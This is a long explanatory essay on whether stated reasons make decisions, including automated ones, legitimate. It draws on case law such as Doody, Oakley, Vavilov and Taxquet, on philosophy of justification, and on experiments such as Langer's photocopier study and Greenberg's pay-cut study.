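# Whether giving reasons makes automated decisions legitimate, and when the stated reasons are only for show

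## What it means to give reasons, and what legitimacy means

Giving reasons means stating why a decision came out as it did, usually in writing and usually to the person it affects. Judges give reasons in their opinions, government offices in refusal letters, and lenders in notices to rejected applicants. Software now makes many such decisions, wholly or partly, and a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text) can write the reasons too. Courts and philosophers often hold that reasons raise public confidence in a decision and show respect for the person affected. Whether reasons lead people to accept a decision is a separate question from whether they make the decision worth accepting.

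### One letter of refusal

Suppose Ruth asks her city for a grant to add a ramp and a downstairs bathroom to her house. Six weeks later, an officer replies: "We refuse your application because your household income is above the scheme's limit of $40,000." Ruth's household income is $43,000.

That sentence is the *stated rationale*, the reasons a decision-maker gives for a decision in a letter, a judgment or a model's output. The scheme does have a limit and Ruth is over it, so her income is also a *justifying reason*, a consideration that supports the decision whether or not it influenced the decision-maker. The *operative basis* of the refusal is the set of factors that actually produced it, so that changing them would have changed the result. Nobody can tell from the letter whether the officer only compared Ruth's income with the limit or refused her because she had disliked her on the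 phone.

Philosophers of action make similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason: normative reasons, which favour an action; motivating reasons, for which someone acts; and reasons that merely explain what the person did. In one example, a corrupt Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will profit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Othello illustrates the difference between a motivating reason and one that merely explains. He kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, and the fact that he believes it happened explains the killing.

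The operative basis is closer to the explanatory reason than to the motivating one, because a factor can influence a decision without the decider treating it as a consideration. An officer who trusts applicants less when their names sound foreign is unlikely to list the name among her reasons, even to herself. The phrase "would have changed the result" is also complicated when two grounds are each sufficient for the decision. Suppose Ruth's file lacks proof that she owns the house, and the officer would have refused on that ground alone. Lowering Ruth's income would then not change the result, even if the officer looked only at income. One has to vary both grounds together to find out what the decision rested on.

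### How a letter can relate to the decision

The same refusal could reach Ruth in at least five forms.

| Kind of rationale | The line in Ruth's letter | What happened in the office |
|---|---|---|
| *Faithful*: matches the operative basis | "We refuse because your income is above the $40,000 limit." | The officer compared the income with the limit and refused for that reason. |
| *Post hoc*: composed after the decider has reached the decision | "We refuse because, on checking, your income is above the limit." | The officer thought the case weak at first sight, then went through the rules and found the limit. |
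| *Placebic*: has the form of a reason and no informative content | "We refuse under the applicable regulations." | Almost anything. |
| *Performative*: meets the demand for reasons, but neither produced the decision nor served as a check on it | "We refuse because other applicants have greater need." | The officer had already refused. A template supplied the sentence and nobody compared it with the file. |
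| *Pretextual*: offered to hide a different motive | "We refuse because your income is above the limit." | Ruth once complained about a colleague. The officer waives the limit for other people. |

The faithful letter and the pretextual one have nearly the same wording, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone. Some of the labels can also apply together. "Placebic" describes a statement's content and "performative" describes its role, and a letter that cites "the applicable regulations" will often be both. A faithful rationale can also be a bad one. An officer who wrote "We refuse because you complained about my colleague" would be giving Ruth the true reason for an indefensible decision.

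A post hoc rationale differs from a performative one, although in both cases the conclusion came before the argument. The officer who started from a hunch may still endorse the income limit as reason enough to refuse. She may have tested the refusal against it, ready to change her mind had Ruth been under the limit. And once she has written the reason down, others can hold her to it. If Ruth produces a tax return showing $39,000, the officer has to pay the grant or explain herself again. None of this is true of the template. If the officer did test the refusal, the income figure is strictly part of its operative basis, because the hunch prompted the refusal but the figure sustained it. Still, people who have already made up their minds tend to test their conclusions gently. If an office's staff never abandon a refusal while writing it up, there is some reason to suspect that they are not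 really testing it.

Faithfulness also differs from sincerity. In *Judicial Sincerity*, an essay on whether judges must believe the reasons they publish, Schwartzman (2008) counts speakers as sincere when they believe what they intend to say. A stated reason is faithful only if it actually caused the decision. Schwartzman notes that people who are mistaken about their own minds can still speak sincerely, so an officer may sincerely report that income decided the matter when the foreign-sounding name did.

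Sincere statements can also mislead. Schwartzman tells of St Athanasius, whose persecutors rowed up to him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed on. In a milder case, a judge sees two sufficient grounds for a ruling, cannot persuade two colleagues to accept the one he prefers, and bases the court's opinion on the other. Schwartzman calls that opinion sincere, but whether it is also candid depends on whether candour means not misleading people or disclosing everything relevant. He thinks judges owe the public sincere reasons but not full disclosure, and the same seems right for a grants officer. Ruth needs a ground that the officer believes is sufficient and did not invent for the occasion.

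### Perceived and normative legitimacy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people under it have faith in it because it has lasted, because they are devoted to its rulers, or because they trust its legality. *Perceived legitimacy* is this belief that a decision or an authority is rightful. Researchers measure it by ratings of fairness and trust, or by behavior such as complying and appealing.

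*Normative legitimacy* is whether a decision or authority is rightful, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about the standard. Joseph Raz argued that a body that gets people to obey normally has a right to their obedience only if following its directives helps them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. For John Rawls, legitimacy depends on whether the state can justify its use of coercion. He also allowed that institutions can be unjust and still legitimate, so Ruth might receive a mistaken refusal from an office that had the right to decide.

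Giving reasons can increase either kind of legitimacy without increasing the other. Suppose the grants office buys software that turns each bare refusal into a page of courteous, specific prose, and changes nothing else. Applicants may well think better of the office, although its refusals are no sounder than before. Suppose instead the office writes, "We refuse because the fund ran out on 9 May and your form arrived on 10 May." If that is what happened, the letter gives the real reason and Ruth can check both dates, which makes the office more justified in exercising power over her. But she may be angrier than if she had received no explanation.

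Some theorists resist such a clean split. David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than people believing it is legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites Beetham but defines legitimacy as the belief itself. He argues that an AI system can perform well and still lack legitimacy because the public does not recognise anyone's right to govern through it. His evidence from the history of social media supports that point. But his definition leaves no word for a system that the public accepts but shouldn't, which is where reasons given only for show do the most harm.

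Psychologists have studied perceived legitimacy through *procedural justice*, which is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. It includes voice, neutrality and respectful treatment. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, founded the field in the 1970s with experiments that compared adversarial hearings, in which the parties present their own cases, with procedures that leave the inquiry to the decider. Participants tended to rate the adversarial hearings as fairer, which Thibaut and Walker attributed to the parties' control over what the decider heard. E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that control was only part of the explanation. In their account, people value a chance to speak even when it cannot alter the result, because they judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. Abiri,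 drawing on Tyler, adds that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when authorities give intelligible explanations that signal neutrality, voice and respect. These findings concern what people believe about a decision's legitimacy. People who value a hearing that cannot alter the result may also value a performative rationale, since the two are similar.

### What reasons are for

Lawyers usually credit giving reasons with four benefits, and courts in several countries have based a legal duty to give reasons on them. A Mozilla Foundation essay on algorithms in public administration lists three practical ones. Having to write reasons down makes the decision-maker more accurate, allows a court or other reviewer to examine the decision, and builds public confidence. The fourth is a matter of principle: an explanation shows respect for the person concerned. These purposes require different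 things of the stated reasons.

Having to give reasons can discipline the person making the decision. An officer who must write down why she refused Ruth has an incentive to read the file first. Schwartzman argues that judges who expect criticism put more effort into a case, and that writing helps them find mistakes in their reasoning. *On the Importance of Being Earnest* (Krotoszynski, 2022) credits sincere reason-giving, rather than the appearance of it, with constraining the discretion of American federal judges. The rationale need not record how the officer's thinking began, so a post hoc one can work if it could have stopped the decision, which a performative one could not. An old objection appears in a story retold by the Mozilla Foundation, in which the English judge Lord Mansfield advised a colonial governor with no legal training never to give reasons for his decisions, because his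 judgments would probably be right and his reasons certainly wrong. If some people decide better than they explain, a duty to explain may push them towards whatever is easiest to write.

Allowing a challenge is the purpose that depends most on a faithful rationale. If the office refused Ruth because of her income, her corrected tax return wins her the grant. If it refused her because of the telephone call, the officer can concede the point about income and find another ground. A strict reviewer can partly fix this by holding the office to the reason it gave and overturning the refusal when that reason fails. Ruth can then challenge the refusal even when the rationale is unfaithful, though the real reason goes unexamined.

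The legal philosopher Martin Golding thought that whether a decision is justifiable depends on how well the judge has reasoned it, not on whether the judge is sincere. Schwartzman grants that a judge may state a sufficient reason without believing it, or believe a reason that is not sufficient. But he argues that judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons when they offer ones they believe, and that the public needs to know their actual grounds to find their mistakes. Golding's point is stronger when the decider has less discretion. If the income limit is absolute, anyone can confirm that the refusal was right, whatever the officer's motive. If she may waive the limit, a letter that only cites it doesn't explain why she chose not to.

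*Showing respect.* Judges exercise the coercive power of the state, often over people who never agreed to come before them, and Schwartzman argues that they owe those people reasons that they can, in principle, understand and accept. On this view, even a judge whose honest reasoning is unsound has shown some respect, because she has treated the losing side as capable of weighing and answering an argument. Respect therefore seems to require sincerity, though a judge who is honestly mistaken about her own motives can still show it. Giving a pretext does not show respect, nor does giving reasons that nobody in the office either believed or disbelieved.

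*Building public confidence.* This is the purpose that giving reasons might serve even if the stated reasons are not the real ones, because confidence depends on what people believe about a process they rarely see. Confidence gained that way lasts only until people find out. As a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, Ruth Bader Ginsburg reported that the court promised an immediate decision to parties who would forgo a written opinion, and that no litigant had accepted in her nearly five years there. This is good evidence that people want reasons, at least people who have gone as far as an appeal. It does not show that they could tell a real explanation from a decorative one, and psychologists have run experiments to test whether even an empty reason is enough.

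### Three questions for every case

1. *Did the stated reason drive the outcome?* To answer, one has to look beyond the text of the reasons, at records, at patterns across many decisions, or at experiments that alter one factor and leave the rest alone.

2. *Would the decision have changed had the reason failed?* The officer who began with a hunch and then checked the limit did not start from the stated reason, but she would have paid the grant had Ruth's income been $39,000. The opposite combination also occurs. An officer may refuse because of income and still have been ready to refuse over the missing proof of ownership, in which case the stated reason drove the outcome and its failure would have made no difference.

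3. *Could the affected person use it to contest the decision?* Ruth can disprove a figure or a date. She cannot disprove "the applicable regulations", and she can do little with "other applicants have greater need" unless the office lets her see how it compared them. Even a faithful and precise reason is of no use to her if nobody has the power, or the duty, to reopen the file.

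## The legal duty to give reasons, and juries that give none

English law has never obliged public authorities to give reasons for all their decisions. Legislation requires some officials to give reasons, and since the early 1990s judges have required the same of others where they thought silence was unfair. In *Doody*, the leading case, the judges wanted reasons mainly so that courts could find mistakes. Arguments about public confidence and respect became more prominent later.

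### How the English duty grew

A judge who sentences a murderer in England must impose life imprisonment. At the time of the House of Lords' decision in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary, a government minister, set the minimum number of years the prisoner would serve for retribution and deterrence. He took advice from the trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice, but in 30 to 60 per cent of cases in sample periods between 1984 and 1988, he set a longer term than the trial judge had recommended. Stephen Doody and three other prisoners could work out roughly what their terms were, mostly from the dates of their first parole reviews. Doody's was 15 years. The Home Secretary would not tell them what the judges had advised or why he had chosen those terms.

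The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that prisoners could make written representations before the minister fixed the term. The minister also had to tell them the substance of the judges' advice and give reasons if he departed from it. Lord Mustill, who wrote the leading opinion, gave two grounds. First, other prisoners hear the reasons for their sentences in court, but a murderer learns his review date without any explanation: "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." Second, courts could overturn the minister's decision for legal error, but a prisoner who was given no reasons had almost no way to find such an error. The Court of Appeal had already reasoned similarly in the case of a prison officer whose appeal board awarded him less than half of what an employment tribunal would have, as Oxford University Press's *Reasons* recounts.

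Lord Mustill acknowledged an "obvious human desire" to know the reason for so grave a decision, but he preferred not to rest the duty on prisoners' rights or on simple humanity. He also did not claim that reasons would raise anyone's confidence in the Home Office. His argument about finding errors does require the reasons the minister acted on, because a plausible justification written by somebody else would not have helped. The minister had argued that a prisoner who knows the facts of his crime can deduce the reasons for himself. Lord Mustill replied that the prisoner still doesn't know how the minister interpreted those facts, or what else the minister had in front of him.

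*Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) refers openly to confidence and respect. Councillors had approved a 3,000-seat football stadium on Green Belt land, which planning policy normally protects from development. Their officers had advised them to refuse permission, and the councillors gave no reasons for disagreeing. A local resident, Chris Oakley, appealed, and the Court of Appeal quashed the permission, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Appeal judges quash football stadium permission over failure to give reasons*.

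Public Law for Everyone's commentary *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) quotes the judges in the case at length. Lord Justice Elias listed all four of the usual benefits of reasons, including public confidence and respect for the individual. He added that consulting the public is worth less if people never learn what influence they had. But he said only that someone who understands a decision will "perhaps" accept it more readily. Lord Justice Sales reached the same result on narrower grounds. He thought that a council must justify departing from its development plan or from Green Belt policy, and that making it give reasons helps ensure it has considered the matter carefully. Elias was tempted to go further and require reasons whenever a decision's reasoning is not intelligible without them, but he left that step for later cases.

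Ten months later the Supreme Court approved *Oakley* in a dispute over a much larger scheme. A developer wanted to build 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected valley near Dover. The council's officers wrote a report of about 135 pages, supporting the scheme only if the developer cut the homes to 365 and accepted conditions that secured a promised hotel. The council's economic advisers thought the smaller scheme would still make money, while the developer's consultants said it would fail. The planning committee met at 6 pm and had approved all 521 homes by 9.38. The council's formal permission set out 183 conditions over more than fifty pages but included no statement of reasons.

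Environmental regulations already required such a statement, and the council admitted that it had broken them. It asked the court only to declare the breach and let it supply the reasons afterwards. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), Lord Carnwath refused and confirmed that the permission was void. The minutes recorded the views of three members, who feared that fewer homes would endanger the scheme and believed that screening would limit the damage to the landscape. They did not show whether the other members agreed. They also did not show why the committee rejected its advisers' view that the smaller scheme was viable, or its officers' view that screening would be largely ineffective. Lord Carnwath noted how hard it was to reconstruct the committee's "operative reasons" from such a record.

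Carnwath quoted an earlier judge's explanation of why the government introduced a duty in 2003 to summarise the reasons for planning permissions. The judge said that members of the public who had taken part in a decision but could not learn the reasons for it had a justifiable grievance, which "undermined confidence in the planning system". The government repealed that duty in 2013 as burdensome and unnecessary, partly because officers' reports usually explain more than a summary would. Carnwath therefore confined the judge-made duty to cases where such documents leave a gap in the explanation. He put less weight on respect for any one person than on open justice, the principle that people should be able to see justice being done. The passage on confidence is a judge's believable account of a complaint, but it doesn't measure confidence.

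When a committee follows its officers' advice, English courts usually infer that it also adopted the officers' reasons. That inference is often right, but a councillor may vote with the report for a motive that appears nowhere in it. The public then has a good justification for the decision but may never learn why the councillor voted for it.

Judges are much stricter about reasons given late. *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) describes a government minister who reinstated several firefighters whom their employer had dismissed for using their positions for private gain. She replaced the dismissals with lighter penalties, explaining that dismissal was too harsh "in the interests of justice". The court called that phrase wholly uninformative, which makes it a good example of a placebic reason. The minister's department produced a fuller explanation a year after the decision, when the fire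 authority had already framed its legal challenge. The judge rejected this explanation because he could not be sure that it gave the reasons held at the time, though he did not question the honesty of the official who wrote it. He sent the cases back for a fresh decision. Courts look at how long the decision-maker waited, whether the new reasons fit the old ones, and whether the whole committee shared them. American judges have a related rule against contrived reasons.

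### Justified to the person affected

The Supreme Court of Canada tied legitimacy more closely to the decision-maker's own reasons in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but there is an exception for children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of a foreign government. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship relied on that exception to cancel his citizenship certificate.

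Vavilov knew why his citizenship had been cancelled, and an analyst had written a report to support the decision. But he had received no answer to his strongest legal argument, that the exception covers only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, which undercover agents do not have. The analyst had not dealt properly with the neighbouring provisions, the treaties or the earlier cases that favoured this reading. The Supreme Court upheld a ruling that quashed the cancellation, and Vavilov kept his citizenship.

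The majority said that reasons protect people from decisions that are arbitrary or appear to be. They repeated an earlier suggestion that people may be more likely to feel fairly treated when they receive reasons. They also held that officials must justify the use of public power to the individuals subject to it, and must explain more when the consequences are severe. Where the law requires reasons, the official's own reasons must justify the decision, even if a lawyer could defend the result on other grounds. A court should not uphold a flawed decision by writing better reasons for it.

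This comes close to requiring officials to state the operative basis for a decision. The court holds an official to the reasons on the record, but doesn't normally ask whether she actually decided for those reasons. An official who decided on a hunch and then wrote careful, complete reasons would probably pass. The affected person still gets a fixed set of reasons to challenge, since the government cannot swap in a new argument whenever an old one fails.

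### The European Union's duty, and decisions that rely on software

The European Union's founding treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of a right to good administration. The duty exists so that individuals can challenge decisions and courts can review them. In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck examined whether EU bodies can still meet this duty when AI systems inform their decisions. They concluded that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the EU's AI Act, then a draft, filled the gaps. The Act adopted in 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them. Data protection law had already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic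 involved" in automated decisions, but Williams notes in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that scholars have long disputed what this phrase means.

How well an authority can explain an automated decision depends largely on the kind of software it uses. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe two English cases about tools that calculate a figure. In one, the Court of Appeal required a London borough to publish and explain its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets. In the other, the High Court held that the Legal Aid Agency could not keep secret the calculator it used to decide a barrister's fee. An authority that discloses such a formula gives an almost perfectly faithful rationale, because anyone can change an input and see how the result changes.

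Reasons are harder to give when a system learns its own patterns from data. Lord Sales, who took the narrower view in *Oakley* and is now on the Supreme Court, pointed out in a lecture that such systems do not attach explanatory weight to particular variables as older statistical models do. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) gives the example of a Home Office tool that graded visa applications by risk and strongly affected their outcomes. An officer who follows such a score can report it but may be unable to say what raised it. Sales expects some authorities to get round the duty by composing justifications afterwards. Courts are suspicious of late reasons, but that would help only if somebody noticed what the authority had done, and a fluent justification issued with the decision would not count as late.

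### Whether respect requires the real reason

Philosophers have argued that people are owed reasons even when giving reasons improves nothing else. They disagree, sometimes without saying so, about whether these must be the real reasons for the decision. In the pretextual version of Ruth's letter, for example, the officer holds Ruth to an income limit out of spite, while waiving it for others.

Rainer Forst, in *The Right to Justification* (2012), holds that everyone has a basic right not to be subject to rules or institutions that nobody can justify to them. The justification has to be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they deny to others, and general, so that everyone affected could accept it. This right requires a good justification, but it does not directly require the officer to disclose her motive. It covers how she applies the rule as well as the rule itself, so Ruth can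 object that the limit binds her and not her neighbours. The refusal therefore fails Forst's test even if nobody knows the officer's motive.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998) has a similar structure. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he argued that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the considerations for and against it, not on the agent's own reasons, which affect what the act means. Suppose the officer never waived the limit for anyone. On Scanlon's view, she could permissibly refuse Ruth even out of spite, though the spite would change what the refusal shows about how she regards Ruth. A good justification is enough to make the refusal permissible, but Ruth must know its operative basis to know how the office has treated her.

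Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) puts more weight on accountability. Darwall argues that people have the standing to make demands of one another and to hold one another to account, and that respecting someone includes recognising that standing. His account seems to require a refusal letter to give the reason the officer actually acted on, though he was not writing about such letters. If Ruth asks the officer to answer for the refusal and the officer gives a reason she didn't act on, the officer has defended the refusal without answering for her own conduct.

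In "The Right to Explanation" (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations of which rules produced an institution's decision about them and what justifies those rules, including when the institution uses opaque algorithms. She bases this right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their interests and values to those who decide about them and to pursue those interests within an institution. People can't easily leave a welfare office or a court system, so they need to know how it works. The explanation of the outcome must identify the rules that were actually applied, but it need not reveal anyone's private thoughts. If Ruth were given a good justification that played no part in the refusal, she would prepare the wrong appeal.

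Darwall's version is the most demanding and perhaps the hardest to satisfy, because officials can be honestly wrong about their own motives. Vredenburgh's is easier to enforce, because an office can usually find out what rule its staff follow by examining many files, even if no single officer can report reliably on herself. Neither argument depends on whether Ruth feels respected, so the office would owe her the truth even if she preferred a kind pretext.

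### The case against requiring reasons

In "Giving Reasons" (1995), Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If the officer writes "We waive the income limit because you care for a disabled son", she commits herself to waiving it for every other applicant who cares for a disabled son. Schauer held that stronger considerations can defeat this commitment, but she now has to explain herself if she refuses the next such applicant. A decider who wants to judge one case on its particular facts, or who doesn't yet know how far her judgement should extend, may therefore do better to give no reason. Schauer saw this as one explanation for why many legal decisions, such as jury verdicts and one-word rulings on evidence, come without reasons.

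Judges accept Schauer's description and often draw the opposite conclusion. Carnwath wanted an explanation in *Dover* partly because the decision would affect how the council applied its policies in future. The generality that worries Schauer lets the next applicant demand equal treatment. His objection is strongest where the rules are new or the facts unusual, and weakest in an office that handles thousands of similar files. Refusing to commit there looks more like leaving room for favouritism than caring for the individual.

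Sales also worried in *Oakley* that a duty to give reasons might deter public-spirited volunteers from serving as councillors and slow down the planning system. Carnwath answered that councillors must have rational grounds anyway, so the duty only makes them disclose those grounds. That answer suits a single official better than a committee. Mr Justice Sedley, in a 1990s case that Dobson quotes, observed that reasons can "demand an appearance of unanimity where there is diversity". Five councillors may vote for a stadium on five different grounds, none shared by a majority. Whoever drafts the committee's reasons must then either list all five or write a rationale that nobody held.

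Sedley also mentioned value judgements that people cannot put into words, and "captious" readers who search reasons for grounds of challenge. Officials who expect such readers have a motive to write defensively, using standard paragraphs that have survived earlier challenges. A duty meant to reveal the actual basis for a decision can therefore produce reasons that are only for show. The minister's "interests of justice" shows that courts will strike down some of these reasons, but it was a crude example, and a better-drafted reason would have been harder to detect.

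### Juries

If public confidence depended on reasons, we would expect people to distrust juries. In England and the United States, a jury of twelve can send a defendant to prison for life without explaining its verdict. English law even makes it a crime for jurors to disclose their deliberations, with limited exceptions.

The European Court of Human Rights considered whether a trial is fair when the jury gives no reasons in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010). A Belgian assize court, in which a jury decides on guilt, had convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering a former government minister and attempting to murder the minister's partner, and sentenced him to twenty years in prison. The court had put 32 questions to the jury about eight defendants. The four about Taxquet covered little more than whether he was guilty of each crime and had planned it. The jury answered yes to all four without giving reasons.

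The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, held that the right to a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons. But the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, and the judges listed procedures that can make this possible: directions from the presiding judge on the law and the evidence, precise questions to the jury, and an appeal. The court found a violation in Taxquet's case because the questions were brief and did not distinguish his part from the other defendants', the indictment did not show which evidence counted against him, and he could appeal only on points of law. It also said that reasoned judgments from professional judges show the parties that they have been heard, which makes them more willing to accept the result.

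Surveys suggest the public trusts juries. When the American Bar Association polled a thousand adults in 1998, 78 per cent called trial by jury the fairest way to determine guilt, and 69 per cent thought juries were the most important part of the justice system. Julian Roberts and Mike Hough also found strong support for juries when they reviewed opinion research from several countries for the British Ministry of Justice in 2009.

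These figures show that an institution can win confidence without giving reasons. Giving reasons may still add to confidence, because juries differ from officials in many other ways that may explain why people trust them. Jurors are drawn from the public, they hear both sides in open court, and in England at least ten of the twelve normally have to agree. The polls also measure the general public's confidence in the jury as an institution. A defendant whom a jury has just convicted might answer differently, and the legal duty to give reasons exists largely for people in his position.

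Juries deserve some of that confidence because their procedures serve some of the same purposes as giving reasons. Deliberation forces jurors to defend their views to one another. The judge's directions tell everyone which findings a guilty verdict requires, and an appeal court can correct those directions if they are wrong. This resembles the English planning cases, where a committee that follows its officers' report need not add its own reasons, because readers can infer them. In both settings the inference may be false. Jurors may have convicted because they disliked the defendant's face, and the judge's directions would not reveal this. The safeguards are therefore better at showing how a verdict could be justified than at showing why the jurors reached it.

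They also don't transfer easily to ordinary administration. Ruth's officer decides alone, without a public hearing, an opposing advocate, or directions that a higher court could check. An office that cited the jury as a precedent for leaving out its reasons would lack the safeguards that juries have.

Belgium changed its law in 2009, after a lower chamber of the European court ruled for Taxquet, to require its assize courts to state the main reasons for a verdict. France passed a similar law in 2011. Comparing the confidence of the public and defendants before and after these reforms would test the claim about reasons more directly than a poll on whether people like juries.

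## Whether an empty reason works, in the photocopier and pay-cut experiments

An experiment can isolate the effect of reasons, which polls about juries can't, by giving some people a reason, withholding it from others and keeping everything else the same. Writers on persuasion often cite one such experiment, at a library photocopier, as proof that any reason works.

### The photocopier queue

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, argued that people often act out of habit in familiar situations, without taking in what others tell them. Someone used to being asked for favours might follow a rule of agreeing whenever the person asking gives a reason. They would notice that a reason had been given, but not whether it contained any information.

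Langer and colleagues tested this on 120 people at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. An experimenter sat within sight of the library's copier until someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay. The experimenter then walked over, said they had 5 or 20 pages, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which is a placebic reason, since nobody uses a copier for anything else. The rest heard "because I'm in a rush", which is a real reason. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

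| What the experimenter added | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

For a small favour, the placebic reason worked as well as the real one, but for a large favour it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues argued that people have no motive to make the effort of examining a reason when letting someone with a shorter job go first delays them only briefly. When the wait is longer, they listen and find no real reason in "I have to make copies". Another possible explanation of the small-favour result is that people did listen, and took "because" as a sign of good manners.

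In another experiment in the same article, Langer and colleagues sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only to be returned to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request, the usual form for memos in that building, sent it back, compared with 60 per cent of those who got a less familiar form. Returning a sheet of paper takes almost no effort, so this too is evidence about trivial matters.

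If the effort explanation is right, an empty reason should work best on the people who have least to lose. Ruth has a strong motive to notice that "the applicable regulations" doesn't explain the decision. But the copier experiment is weak evidence about her letter. Even a "large" favour meant only a few more minutes at a machine, and the person asking was a stranger with no authority. People can also let a stranger go first without believing he has a right to. A German experiment has since tested a placebo explanation in actual refusal letters.

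### How much the photocopier result can support

The groups were very small. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, calculated that the placebic reason raised agreement to a small favour by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. That is just over the usual threshold of two standard errors. The more interesting claim, that the placebic reason loses its effect when the favour is large, depends on the difference between its effects on small and large favours. Gelman estimated that difference at 33 points with a standard error of 19, which chance could produce fairly easily. Even the real reason's advantage for large favours was only a trend in the original analysis.

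The comparison is also weakened because the experimenters did not control how many pages the other person had brought, which partly determined whether a favour counted as large. People with two pages to copy were more likely to be in the large-favour group than people with thirty, and they may also have been in more of a hurry.

Most people agreed to the plain request when the favour was small, and three-quarters refused the placebic one when it was large. The experiment still became a popular lesson about the power of the word "because". Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote, contrary to these findings, that people rejected the plain request and accepted almost anything that looked like an explanation.

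Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier experiment with different reasons and failed to reproduce the result. In her first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". In two more studies, of 42 and 96 people, people also agreed less often to requests with reasons within the asker's control than to the requests Langer and colleagues had used. Folkes concluded that people do consider what they hear, even in a request about a copier. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular one. Folkes's work was only a partial replication because she had changed the wordings, and it was the only one Gelman found when searching.

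Her result also bears on faithfulness. "I don't want to wait" may well be someone's true reason for jumping a queue, but it works badly. A person who only wanted to get to the machine would do better to pretend to be ill. If officials face the same reaction, those who must give reasons will be tempted to give the most acceptable one, which need not be the one they acted on.

### A pay cut explained well and badly

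Most research on explanations measures how people rate a decision. Jerald Greenberg, a professor of management, instead measured what people did after a decision they could not refuse. His 1990 paper, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied three factories in the American Midwest where one company made small mechanical parts. After losing two large contracts, the company cut everyone's pay at two of the plants by 15 per cent for ten weeks to avoid layoffs.

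At Plant A, which had 64 workers, the company president spent about ninety minutes explaining the cut. He showed cash-flow charts, said the cut would apply to him too, and repeatedly said how sorry he was. Questions took up about an hour of the meeting. At Plant B, which had 53 workers, a vice president spoke for about fifteen minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts, called such cuts "an unfortunate fact of life", and offered to answer one or two questions before catching a plane. Plant C, with 66 workers, had no cut and served as the comparison.

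Each week, headquarters staff who did not know what Greenberg expected measured the percentage of stock that had disappeared and was not accounted for by sales, waste or normal use. Greenberg treated this percentage as the theft rate, though it would also include anything workers had lost. The three plants' rates did not differ significantly before or after the pay cut, but during it they averaged 8.9 per cent at Plant B, 5.7 per cent at Plant A and 3.7 per cent at Plant C. Theft at Plant B more than doubled during the cut and fell back to normal when full pay returned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Ties Unexplained Pay Cuts to Thefts*. Twelve of the 52 workers at Plant B also resigned during the cut, compared with one at Plant A and none at Plant C.

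Greenberg also asked the workers to rate how fair their pay was, on a scale from 20 to 90. During the cut, the average fell from about 57 to 40 at Plant B but only from 61 to 60 at Plant A. Yet theft also rose significantly at Plant A, though by less than at Plant B. From the questionnaires alone, one would have concluded that the president's speech removed the whole effect of the cut. Greenberg could not trace thefts to individuals, so the workers who called their pay fair may not have been the ones who stole. Still, the difference between the ratings and the thefts is a reason for caution about the many studies that rely only on ratings.

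Workers at both plants heard the same basic reason, the lost contracts, and nothing suggests that it was false. Greenberg therefore compared a brief, brisk explanation with a long, apologetic one, and did not test what happens when people get no reason, an empty one or a lie. The two meetings differed in warmth, length and the speaker's rank, and he acknowledged that he could not separate these influences. In later experiments he varied detail and sensitivity separately. In their review of this research, *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005) report that each helped and that explanations with both worked best.

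Greenberg also tested each speech at only one plant. He chose at random which plant would hear which speech, but an existing difference between the workforces could still have produced the result. He mentioned different attitudes to stealing as one possibility. The timing makes this less likely, because the theft rates moved apart when the pay cut began and came together when it ended.

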